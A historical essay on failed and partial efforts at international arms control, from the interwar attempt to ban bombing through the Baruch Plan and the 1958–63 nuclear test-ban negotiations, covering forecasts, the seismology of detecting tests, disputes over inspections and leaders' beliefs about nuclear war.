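The officials almost certainly believed their forecasts. The government kept its conclusions from the public, so they were not meant to sway voters. It also acted on them. London's police commissioner asked for some 17,000 regular troops to control the expected flight from the capital, and in April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. But the original multiplier came from the Air Staff, which had a professional interest in bombing being seen as powerful.

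Germany was not preparing for the war that Britain feared. Reiner Pommerin's chapter *Between "Douhetism" and "Close Air Support"*, in *Airpower in 20th Century*, finds that German doctrine did not provide for terrorizing civilians by area bombing, as the Italian general Giulio Douhet had recommended in the 1920s, and that German industry did not produce heavy four-engined bombers for the purpose. Pommerin writes that Walther Wever, the first chief of the Luftwaffe's general staff, considered the bomber the decisive weapon of air war but gave priority to working with the army and navy against enemy forces. Geography probably encouraged this. In a central European war, the Luftwaffe's strategic targets lay within 120 miles of the German border, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of James Corum's history of the Luftwaffe.

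British planners were therefore wrong about what the Germans believed, perhaps because many British airmen held Douhet's theory themselves. But the Luftwaffe did bomb London heavily in 1940–41, as the planners had feared, even though its doctrine did not call for that kind of war.

French leaders had other priorities. The army wanted aircraft to support its troops and many airmen wanted an independent bombing force, so in 1933 the air ministry compromised on an aircraft type meant to bomb, fight and scout. In diplomacy, France cared most about guarantees against Germany. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, it proposed giving the League of Nations control of the heaviest bombers.

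### The attempt to ban bombing

The conference agreed on the principle within six months, resolving in July 1932 to prohibit air attacks on civilians absolutely. De Madariaga's *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932) records that the parties would also give up all bombing of one another, subject to agreement on how to make the rule effective. Enforcement was much harder to agree on. Among other problems, a government could convert its airliners into bombers, so an effective ban also meant controlling civil aviation.

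In May 1933 Britain proposed to abolish bombing except "for police purposes" in outlying regions, which in practice meant the edges of its empire. The proposal caused an outcry, according to Press Association's *Aerial Bombing*, and critics asked sarcastically why only remote regions should enjoy these fruits of civilization. Captain Harold Balfour defended the exception in a question recorded in Hansard for 26 June 1933. He argued that aircraft were the only economical way to meet Britain's treaty obligations in certain territories, and that the alternative was ground warfare with heavier casualties.

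So Britain insisted on keeping bombers for cheap colonial policing while its leaders warned that bombers could devastate its cities. One explanation is that the leaders were less afraid than their speeches suggested. Another is that ministers doubted any ban would last beyond the first week of a war, so they saw little point in giving up something useful to get one. The burial forms fit the second explanation better.

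The quarrel between France and Germany would probably have prevented the ban anyway. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, and Hitler demanded the immediate right to build prohibited weapons. France objected, and Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference on 14 October 1933, according to EBSCO's *Geneva Disarmament Conference*. In 1934 the conference's president, Arthur Henderson, presented the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, with another plan to outlaw bombing, again with an exception for police bombing. Time reported that Barthou was not impressed. France had bombers that could reach Berlin or Rome in less than four hours.

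All these governments feared bombing. But France also feared a rearmed Germany, and no revision to the forecasts of bombing casualties would have changed that.

### Warnings before Hiroshima, and a remark at Potsdam

Before the atomic bomb existed, some people already saw it as a danger to everyone. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control, the regulation by international agreement of atomic weapons and the science and materials behind them. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says he mainly came across as a possible security risk.

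In June 1945 a committee of scientists from the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, put a similar case to the US government. The Franck Report argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because Soviet scientists knew enough to retrace the work. It also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and damage the trust that international control required. The committee suggested first demonstrating the bomb to observers from other countries in an uninhabited place. Its members feared the race more than they feared the Soviet Union, but had no power over how the government used the bomb.

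President Harry Truman could have opened the subject at the Potsdam conference. On 24 July 1945 he told Stalin casually that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not call it atomic or propose to discuss it. Stalin answered that he hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Truman and Churchill came away thinking he had not understood, but Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years.

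Both leaders now knew about the bomb, but Truman did not know how much Stalin knew, and his remark was too vague to make the bomb's existence common knowledge. His vagueness may also have confirmed for Stalin that the Americans were hiding something. But nothing suggests that Truman could have stopped the Soviet project by being franker, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki two weeks later gave Stalin a much stronger reason to speed it up. He ordered a crash programme before the end of August.

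### What Washington and Moscow feared

American officials disagreed about how the atomic bomb would affect war. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the army saw it as a useful way to slow Soviet troops, while the air force came to see it as a way to deliver a knockout blow. Others thought atomic weapons had made major war suicidal.

Individual officials also changed their views. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, opposed giving the Soviet Union atomic information without a real concession in return. By July 1945 he wanted Moscow to liberalize at home before any cooperation. By September he had dropped that demand and proposed a covenant under which the Soviets would not build a bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and not use the bombs it had. Zaidi and Dafoe think his approaching retirement may have made it easier for him to propose something so ambitious.

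General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. In an analysis presented to Congress in January 1946, he wrote that either the world must have an enforceable ban or the United States and its dependable allies must have exclusive supremacy, and he expected the second outcome.

As far as historians can tell, Stalin was not much afraid of the bomb's destructiveness or of an arms race. He expected to catch up, or to compensate with larger conventional forces. In September 1946 he told the British journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. The remark is weak evidence that he thought the weapon unimportant, since a leader without a bomb has every reason to belittle one, and his crash programme to build one is strong evidence that he thought it important. But the remark is consistent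 with other evidence that he saw the bomb as a tool of pressure and worried mainly that the Americans would use it to get their way in negotiations.

### Three plans and a vote

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare the American position, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the Manhattan Project. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 assumed that inspectors could not reliably catch cheats if states kept their own uranium mines and plants that could help make bombs, so it proposed that an international authority own them instead. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would be left with all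 of them if the system collapsed. The report also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it unusable in bombs, which turned out to be technically impossible.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN, partly because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a different proposal.

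| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | International authority owns mines and dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages only the dangerous activities, and inspects or licenses the rest | Ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end of a staged process | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
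| Punishing violations | Not covered | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not covered | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Acheson and Lilienthal's committee deliberately left punishment and the veto out of its plan, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch tried to settle both issues, which gave the Soviets two more clauses to object to.

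In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, the historian David Holloway examined cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, that he was worried the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any checking. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". The next day Molotov denounced the Baruch Plan at the UN as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might find atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". When the Americans kept attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control, Molotov suggested adding a call for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved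 two days later.

The letter and the cables suggest that the Soviet Union was repairing its debating position, although the public statements alone could be read as convergence, with Moscow slowly accepting the American case for inspection. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov's attention to the talks does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin already had his crash programme, and he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from being the only atomic power. However, the cables deal with what to say at the UN, so they do not give a full account of what Stalin feared.

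At the end of December 1946 the Commission voted on a report that contained Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### How long the monopoly would last

American willingness to bargain depended partly on how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb of its own. The forecasts varied enormously.

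| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, senior science administrators | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| From November 1945 | General Groves | Usually twenty years |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
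| July 1948 and 24 August 1949 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that forecasts by the Office of Reports and Estimates, the CIA's analytical branch, became more precise but less accurate as the office did more analysis.

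The analysts went wrong mainly by underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and did not know about deposits in the Urals that Soviet miners were already exploiting in 1946. They also discounted a good clue. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Total American production was 3–5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that Soviet ore reserves could not support such a programme, and trusted their estimate of the reserves over the report. Steury suggests that the analysts, who were mostly scientists, were not used to relying on secret informants.

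Jervis described leaders resisting evidence of a rival's hostility in the same way, but here the mistake concerned a rival's engineering. Contempt played some part. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe give a rough calculation, which they credit to Carl Shulman, that the Soviet economy of 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. A project of that size was a heavy burden for a country recovering from invasion, but it was within reach for a dictator who wanted a bomb badly.

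The forecasts mattered because Groves controlled much of the secret information behind them and could tell critics that they did not know the facts. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman's belief in early 1946 that the monopoly would last came directly from Groves. A president who expected the monopoly to last for many years had little reason to give up the bomb quickly. The same complacency may have made war less likely, because several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, and good information about the Soviet programme might have strengthened their case.

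American aircraft and analysts found traces of the explosion within days. Burr recounts that on 9 September 1949 the head of the CIA gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, which listed an atomic explosion in Asia as its first hypothesis. Stalin had kept the test secret and probably did not know that Washington could detect one. The Americans had therefore underestimated the Soviet ability to build a bomb, while the Soviets had underestimated the American ability to detect a test.

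### Would shared fear have saved the Baruch Plan?

American scientists had recognized a shared hazard by 1946, and Stalin probably had not. That difference could explain the failure that year, but Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, and at least four other obstacles have to be ruled out before differing beliefs can be called the cause.

The order of steps in the Baruch Plan may have been enough to make the Soviet Union reject it. The Soviets would have had to allow an early survey of their raw materials, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls worked. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

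Invented numbers can illustrate how hard this would be to fix by persuasion. Suppose that staying out of the plan was worth 0 to Stalin and a world without atomic bombs was worth 1, but that opening up his country and then watching the Americans keep their bombs was worth −9. He would join only if he was at least 90% sure that the United States would finish the process. If he feared an arms race twice as much, so that success was worth 2, he would still have to be about 82% sure. His fear would have to grow ninefold to bring the figure down to 50%. A safer sequence could also bring it down to 50%, without changing his mind about the bomb, if it cut his loss from an American betrayal from 9 to 1. But no sequence was safe for both sides. Gromyko's proposal put the destruction of American bombs at the start, which moved most of the risk to the United States.

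Inspection was just as difficult, for the reason Coe and Vaynman give. The US military wanted to know what the Soviet Union could do, and a survey thorough enough to show this would also have produced a list of targets. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about that. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot published a book calling for an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Stalin also opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and such openness could have threatened his rule at home.

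The veto is the least convincing of the four, although Baruch made it the centre of his case. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it made no practical difference, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not it had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet delegation still had a reason to insist on the veto, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Skobel'tsyn expected that any controlling organization would in reality probably be American. Both sides had also promised not to give way on the veto, and that alone could block a deal.

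With American conventional forces demobilizing rapidly and Soviet troops still in Europe, Washington also regarded its atomic monopoly as its deterrent and would not surrender it without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *International control*. Baruch and his advisers thought they were already offering as much as the United States safely could. They preferred no deal to a weaker one because, without a deal, they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades.

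These obstacles depended partly on what people feared. If Truman and Stalin had both been as alarmed as Bohr, they would have had a reason to look for a fairer sequence and to accept more intrusive inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe's list of changes that might have made control possible includes leaders who were far more concerned about an arms race. But they call these changes distant counterfactuals, and the list also includes a Soviet Union content with junior status and two sides equal in both conventional and nuclear power.

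The two leaders' beliefs may also not have been far apart. The widest gap was between the American scientists and Stalin, and the scientists did not decide American policy. By mid-1946 both the Truman administration and the Soviet Union were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Both leaders treated the bomb as a source of power over the other, and they probably judged each other's intentions fairly well. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko was speaking in hindsight and had defended the Soviet position, but his account matches what both governments did at the time.

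The Americans who did see a shared hazard eventually stopped pressing for a deal. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer had lost hope of one, and he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw the United States from the talks. Soviet leaders did not accept that nuclear war would ruin both sides until the 1950s, after Stalin's death and the hydrogen bomb.

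## The hydrogen bomb, fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons, 1952–1969

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of light atoms, and its designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like. The United States tested the principle on 1 November 1952 with a device that no aircraft could deliver. The Soviet Union exploded a transportable bomb on 12 August 1953, and the United States followed with a deliverable weapon on 1 March 1954. Within a few years, American and Soviet leaders accepted that a war fought with such weapons would ruin both countries. But they did not agree to limit testing by treaty until 1963, and that treaty left most of the arms race unrestricted.

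### When each leadership accepted that nobody would win

Soviet officials at first saw the hydrogen bomb as a way to catch up. In July 1953 Avraami Zavenyagin, a senior manager of the weapons programme, told the Communist Party's Central Committee that it would end a second American monopoly. President Dwight Eisenhower, by contrast, warned the United Nations on 8 December 1953 that nuclear weapons gravely threatened humanity. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute material to an international pool for peaceful use, a plan known as "Atoms for Peace".

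The American Castle Bravo test of March 1954 exploded with a force of 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT), three times what its designers had predicted. Its radioactive debris, or fallout, came down across 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and on a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. On 11 March the public learned that the test had forced unplanned evacuations. The next day Georgii Malenkov, the Soviet head of government, said in an election speech that war between the two countries "would mean the end of world civilization". TIME's *The Cold War* commented that this was new to the Russians, whose leaders had always told them that another war would destroy only capitalism.

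Soviet physicists gave the same warning in secret. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe it in the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994), using Soviet party archives. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the weapons programme, and three colleagues wrote that defence against hydrogen bombs was practically impossible, and that about a hundred of them could end all life on earth. Their minister sent the draft to Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Party, on 1 April 1954. It mentions an American explosion that took place on 27 March, so the physicists must have finished it about two weeks after Malenkov spoke. Smirnov and Zubok guess that Malenkov had already heard what it would say.

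The physicists' fear of fallout was sincere, but it probably rested on too high an estimate, as with the British bombing forecasts. A few years later Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated that radiation from each megaton exploded in the atmosphere might claim up to 10,000 victims over several thousand years. At that rate, a hundred bombs of Bravo's size would claim up to about 15 million, in addition to everyone killed by blast, fire and heavy fallout nearby. That would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it.

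Malenkov's colleagues soon made him retreat. On the day of his speech another Soviet leader, Anastas Mikoyan, had repeated the usual line that Soviet hydrogen bombs deterred aggressors. In April Khrushchev and Molotov criticized him sharply, and by the end of the month Malenkov was saying that an atomic attack would lead to the collapse of capitalism. The physicists' article was blocked from publication, presumably by Khrushchev, Molotov or both. In early 1955 the Party removed Malenkov as head of government.

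The decree against Malenkov, which Khrushchev read aloud in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), called his remark about civilization "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". It said such talk could make people passive and so help imperialists who relied on atomic blackmail. That is an objection to making the remark in public, and it would apply even if Malenkov was right. Khrushchev did add that a war would end capitalism and expand Soviet borders. But he was also removing a rival, and the decree blamed Malenkov for bad farm policy, too much enthusiasm for light industry and his friendship with Beria, the executed secret police chief.

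Khrushchev's position changed within months. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Georgi Zhukov, that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded in a month. Zhukov answered that if each side dropped 300 or 400 bombs, one could imagine what would happen to the atmosphere. Only an interpreter was with them, so neither man was speaking for a public audience, and Smirnov and Zubok are confident that Zhukov had Khrushchev's consent. Khrushchev later recalled that the summit had convinced the Soviet leaders that their enemies feared them too. In 1956 the Party formally replaced the doctrine that a new world war was inevitable with one of "peaceful coexistence".

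| Date | Event | Months after Eisenhower's UN speech |
|---|---|---|
| December 1953 | Eisenhower warns of the threat to humanity | 0 |
| March 1954 | Malenkov says war would end civilization | 3 |
| April 1954 | Malenkov retracts | 4 |
| July 1955 | Zhukov agrees with Eisenhower in private | 19 |
| February 1956 | The Party drops the doctrine of inevitable war | 26 |

The Soviet head of government was therefore about three months behind the American president, and official doctrine was a little over two years behind. These lags are rough. Eisenhower's speech was partly propaganda, and his declared strategy of "massive retaliation" still threatened a huge nuclear response to aggression. Malenkov may also have begun to change his position before March 1954. In *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union*, Gascoigne (1953) took some satisfaction from a speech in which Malenkov claimed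 to have the hydrogen bomb and denied that the world was bound to drift into a third world war. That was three days before the Soviet test.

The shared belief did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union carried out three nuclear tests before Stalin died and sixteen between August 1953 and the end of 1955, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb*. The belief also did not make Soviet leaders consistently cautious. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Moscow reminded Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach them, and Mikoyan boasted the next year that this had decided the fate of Egypt. Smirnov and Zubok conclude that understanding the danger sharpened the confrontation, because a leader who knows that his opponents dread nuclear war may find threats more useful.

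### Mao does the sum differently

China was allied to the Soviet Union but did not accept the new doctrine. On 18 November 1957 Mao Zedong told a conference of Communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third, or perhaps half, of the world's 2.7 billion people. He called this prospect very scary but said it "would not be that bad even if it were a half", because imperialism would disappear, the survivors would all live under socialism, and the population would recover within a century (Mao 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*). His comments on nuclear war were among the remarks that shocked the Kremlin, according to *Mao, Khrushchev, and the Moscow Conference, 1957*.

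Mao accepted that a nuclear war might kill half the world's people. He disagreed with Khrushchev's new line mainly about whether a society could survive such losses and what might justify them. More test data could have corrected his picture of fallout, but could not have settled whether a socialist world would be worth that many deaths.

It is hard to know how much of this Mao believed. The same speech called for fifteen years of peace so that the Communist countries could outgrow the West, and he described nuclear war as something the imperialists might force on China. He also had no bomb, which gave him the same reason to belittle it that Stalin had in 1946. But his Soviet allies had to take the speech seriously, because a month earlier they had promised to help China build nuclear weapons and to supply a sample bomb. They withdrew that promise in June 1959.

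### Geneva, 1958: what the seismologists agreed

Fallout harmed people in peacetime and crossed borders. Debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan later in 1954. The American chemist Linus Pauling predicted that continued testing would cause more cancer deaths, while Edward Teller, a leading promoter of the hydrogen bomb, answered that cigarettes shortened lives far more. In the Soviet Union, Khrushchev personally approved Sakharov's articles on the dangers of testing, and Soviet journals published them in translation for foreign readers. The articles were good propaganda, but Sakharov had made the estimates in them himself.

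By 1957 the Soviet and American governments were both willing to discuss a test ban, but they disagreed over the order of steps, much as they had over the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union wanted testing to stop before a monitoring system was set up, and the United States wanted the monitoring system first. Each also preferred to stop just after finishing its own tests. On 31 March 1958, nine days after completing a large test series, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. The United States was about to begin its own series, and a US working group called a halt before the end of that series undesirable in a paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

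Eisenhower proposed that scientists meet to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. In a letter to Khrushchev, he called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty), the Soviets took this to mean that the treaty was coming and the scientists would settle the details. The Americans meant that the scientists would find out whether a treaty was possible. So Moscow sent a senior diplomat with its experts, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

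The Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, found that tests in the air and the sea were easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. A distant observer can detect a deep underground explosion only by its seismic waves, which resemble those of an earthquake. The experts accepted the direction of the ground's first movement as a way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake the ground at some stations first moves down. The method works only if several stations record that first movement clearly, and the experts had data from just one underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (thousand tons of TNT) in 1957.

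The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of underground events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events down to five kilotons. Both sides accepted a system based on his plan. That left between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year, depending on the estimate. The West wanted an on-site inspection after any suspicious event, but the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection, and the conference did not settle the disagreement.

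### The big hole

Negotiations on a treaty opened on 31 October 1958, and the three nuclear powers soon stopped testing while they talked. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that new underground tests had produced weaker signals than expected. Penney's network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a five-kiloton explosion.

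Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed how a country might cheat. If it exploded a bomb in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of crumbling. The seismic signal might then shrink by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton explosion. A US government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. According to an estimate in a Caltech article, a cavity for a five-kiloton explosion would take about two years to excavate, and such holes might cost between $5 million and $20 million each. When the United States tried to prepare a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, by 1965 it had spent more than the planned $3.2 million and had not started construction.

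Even so, the idea undid much of what the experts had agreed in 1958. The Office of the Historian's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* records that American and British advisers concluded the "large hole" required them to re-examine the whole monitoring system. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a ban was paying people to find ways around it. The American physicist Hans Bethe recalled their shock that Washington thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

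Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959. They needed a formula for calculating an explosion's seismic magnitude from its yield, but they drew different conclusions from the same five American explosions, as Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* | *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* |
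| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton explosion | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Earthquakes a year larger than a 1-kiloton explosion | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The two formulas give almost the same results for large explosions but different results for small ones. Because small earthquakes are so common, a difference of half a unit of magnitude changed the number that could be mistaken for explosions eightfold. The Soviets left out readings from between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the earth weakens the waves. The Americans kept them and accused the Soviets of being selective with their data.

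The scientists all sided with their own countries. Barth notes that no Soviet defended the standard American seismograph and no American criticized it. He found no sign in the transcripts that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The best evidence of sincerity is that Bethe wanted a test ban but still joined Latter in presenting the theory of the big hole.

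Later measurements showed that both delegations were wrong. By 1981 seismologists had settled on a formula for the Nevada test site that gave a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two claims. At the main Soviet test site the figure was 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had argued. The comparison is rough because several magnitude scales were in use. But American pessimism was the more damaging error. According to Richards and Zavales, by the early 1970s almost no earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China looked like a five-kiloton explosion.

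Emanuel Adler's account, in which experts bring rival governments to a common view, fits these meetings badly. The scientists came as members of national delegations, and each knew which answer would help his own government. An unofficial meeting in 1962 went better. At a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private gatherings of scientists from both sides, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismic stations in each other's countries. Both governments took up the idea within months, but they never agreed on the number of stations.

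### Twenty inspections, or three

The argument about seismology gradually became an argument about the number of inspections. In 1960 the United States proposed to exclude underground tests below magnitude 4.75 and to make about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold, but wanted a moratorium on the smaller tests as well and did not say how many inspections it would accept. In 1961 it offered three. That September it resumed testing, and in October it exploded a bomb of over 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. By 1962 it was refusing inspections altogether. After the Cuban missile crisis Khrushchev again offered two or three, and President John F. Kennedy asked for eight to ten.

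In 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 unexplained seismic events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are twelve, and the Soviets carry out one secret test that looks like the rest. If inspectors choose at random which events to inspect, three inspections have a 23% chance of finding the test, and eight have a 62% chance. But one test is seldom much use to a weapons designer. If the Soviets carry out five, three inspections have a 68% chance of finding at least one, and eight have a 98% chance.

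These figures overstate the inspectors' chances, because inspectors would also have to find the right spot. When the United States exploded a bomb in a New Mexico salt dome in 1961, the calculated position was so far off that the real site lay outside the area the Soviets had proposed to open. A test in a big enough hole might not register at all. Still, the number of unexplained events matters a great deal. If there were a hundred, the low end of Romney's 1959 estimate, twenty inspections would have only a one-in-five chance of finding a single test. Better earthquake counts should have led Washington to accept fewer inspections, and the number it demanded did fall by half or more.

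Seismology could not address Moscow's main objection, which was that inspectors would spy. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here with little change. There was also opposition in Washington. Edward Teller told Republican congressmen that the Soviet terms amounted to an unpoliced moratorium, and Kennedy would probably have lacked the Senate votes for a comprehensive ban even if he and Khrushchev had resolved their remaining difference over the number of inspections.

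On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without a moratorium on underground tests. In Moscow, Kennedy's envoy, W. Averell Harriman, tried once more for a comprehensive ban but gave up after a few days. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union then concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not provide for inspections because each side could watch for the banned tests with its own instruments. The treaty also prohibited any other nuclear explosion that sent radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

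Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspectors and added little fallout. It also met the demands of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The two governments had agreed to stop the tests that contaminated the air, a danger they shared, but they went on improving the weapons they aimed at each other.

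### How much did Cuba change?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two came close to war. The test ban treaty followed nine months later. Smirnov and Zubok say that only this confrontation sobered both sides, and Richards and Zavales say it convinced them they needed better relations. Both governments had accepted by 1956 how severe the harm from hydrogen bombs would be, so the crisis can't have taught either leader much about that. But it could have raised their estimates of how likely a war was by showing them how easily one might start.

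The timing makes it hard to give the Cuban missile crisis most of the credit for the 1963 test ban treaty. Britain and the United States had proposed almost the same treaty on 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis, and Khrushchev had turned it down. Three months after the crisis, talks on inspections and automatic seismic stations broke up without agreement. Something else must have helped to change Khrushchev's mind by July 1963.

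Fallout explains why the treaty banned atmospheric but not underground tests better than it explains why the treaty was signed in 1963. Governments carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year, and American scientists warned that radioactive iodine might make milk unsafe. That increased American support for a ban on atmospheric tests. But people had been protesting against nuclear testing since 1954, and Khrushchev did not have to answer to voters.

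Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened their first meeting by talking about the burden of military spending. But a treaty that allowed unlimited underground testing could not have saved him much money. A military explanation for his accepting it is more plausible. When Eisenhower proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, only the Americans knew how to test underground, and Khrushchev objected that they would go on testing. The Soviet Union did not carry out its first underground nuclear test until October 1961. By 1963 both sides could test underground, and the United States had less need for the very large warheads that required open-air tests.

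Harriman thought China explained Khrushchev's interest in a test ban. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes his telegram of 18 July, in which he was "beginning to piece together a logical theory". He expected China to refuse to sign and most other countries to join, which would let Khrushchev isolate Beijing on an issue that mattered to poorer countries. Harriman was inferring this motive, but Soviet and Chinese delegations were holding hostile talks in Moscow that month, and no other explanation fits the summer of 1963 so closely. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to deal with each other, and the quarrel with China gave Khrushchev a reason to accept an offer that had already been made.

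### Two governments worry about China in turn

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted China to have the bomb, so they might have been expected to agree about it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, some State Department officials thought in 1958 that Moscow favoured a test ban partly to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany and China, two countries it "genuinely fears". Moscow withdrew its nuclear aid to China the following year, even though this angered an ally. That suggests the officials were right, although Moscow also wanted to protect the test ban talks.

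Khrushchev said the opposite to Americans. In September 1959, three months after he cut off the aid, he told his American escort that one nuclear bomb does not make a great power. He repeated the point when asked in July 1963, according to an intelligence report held by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents.

Kennedy was openly worried by then, at least among his advisers. He told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether he meant an attack. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* cites William Foster, Kennedy's arms control director, who said a year later that Kennedy had been willing to consider "politically dangerous moves" against China. Foster also mentioned an "accidental" bombing that Washington might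 have arranged with Moscow. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that Khrushchev would not even admit to being worried when Harriman raised China's programme.

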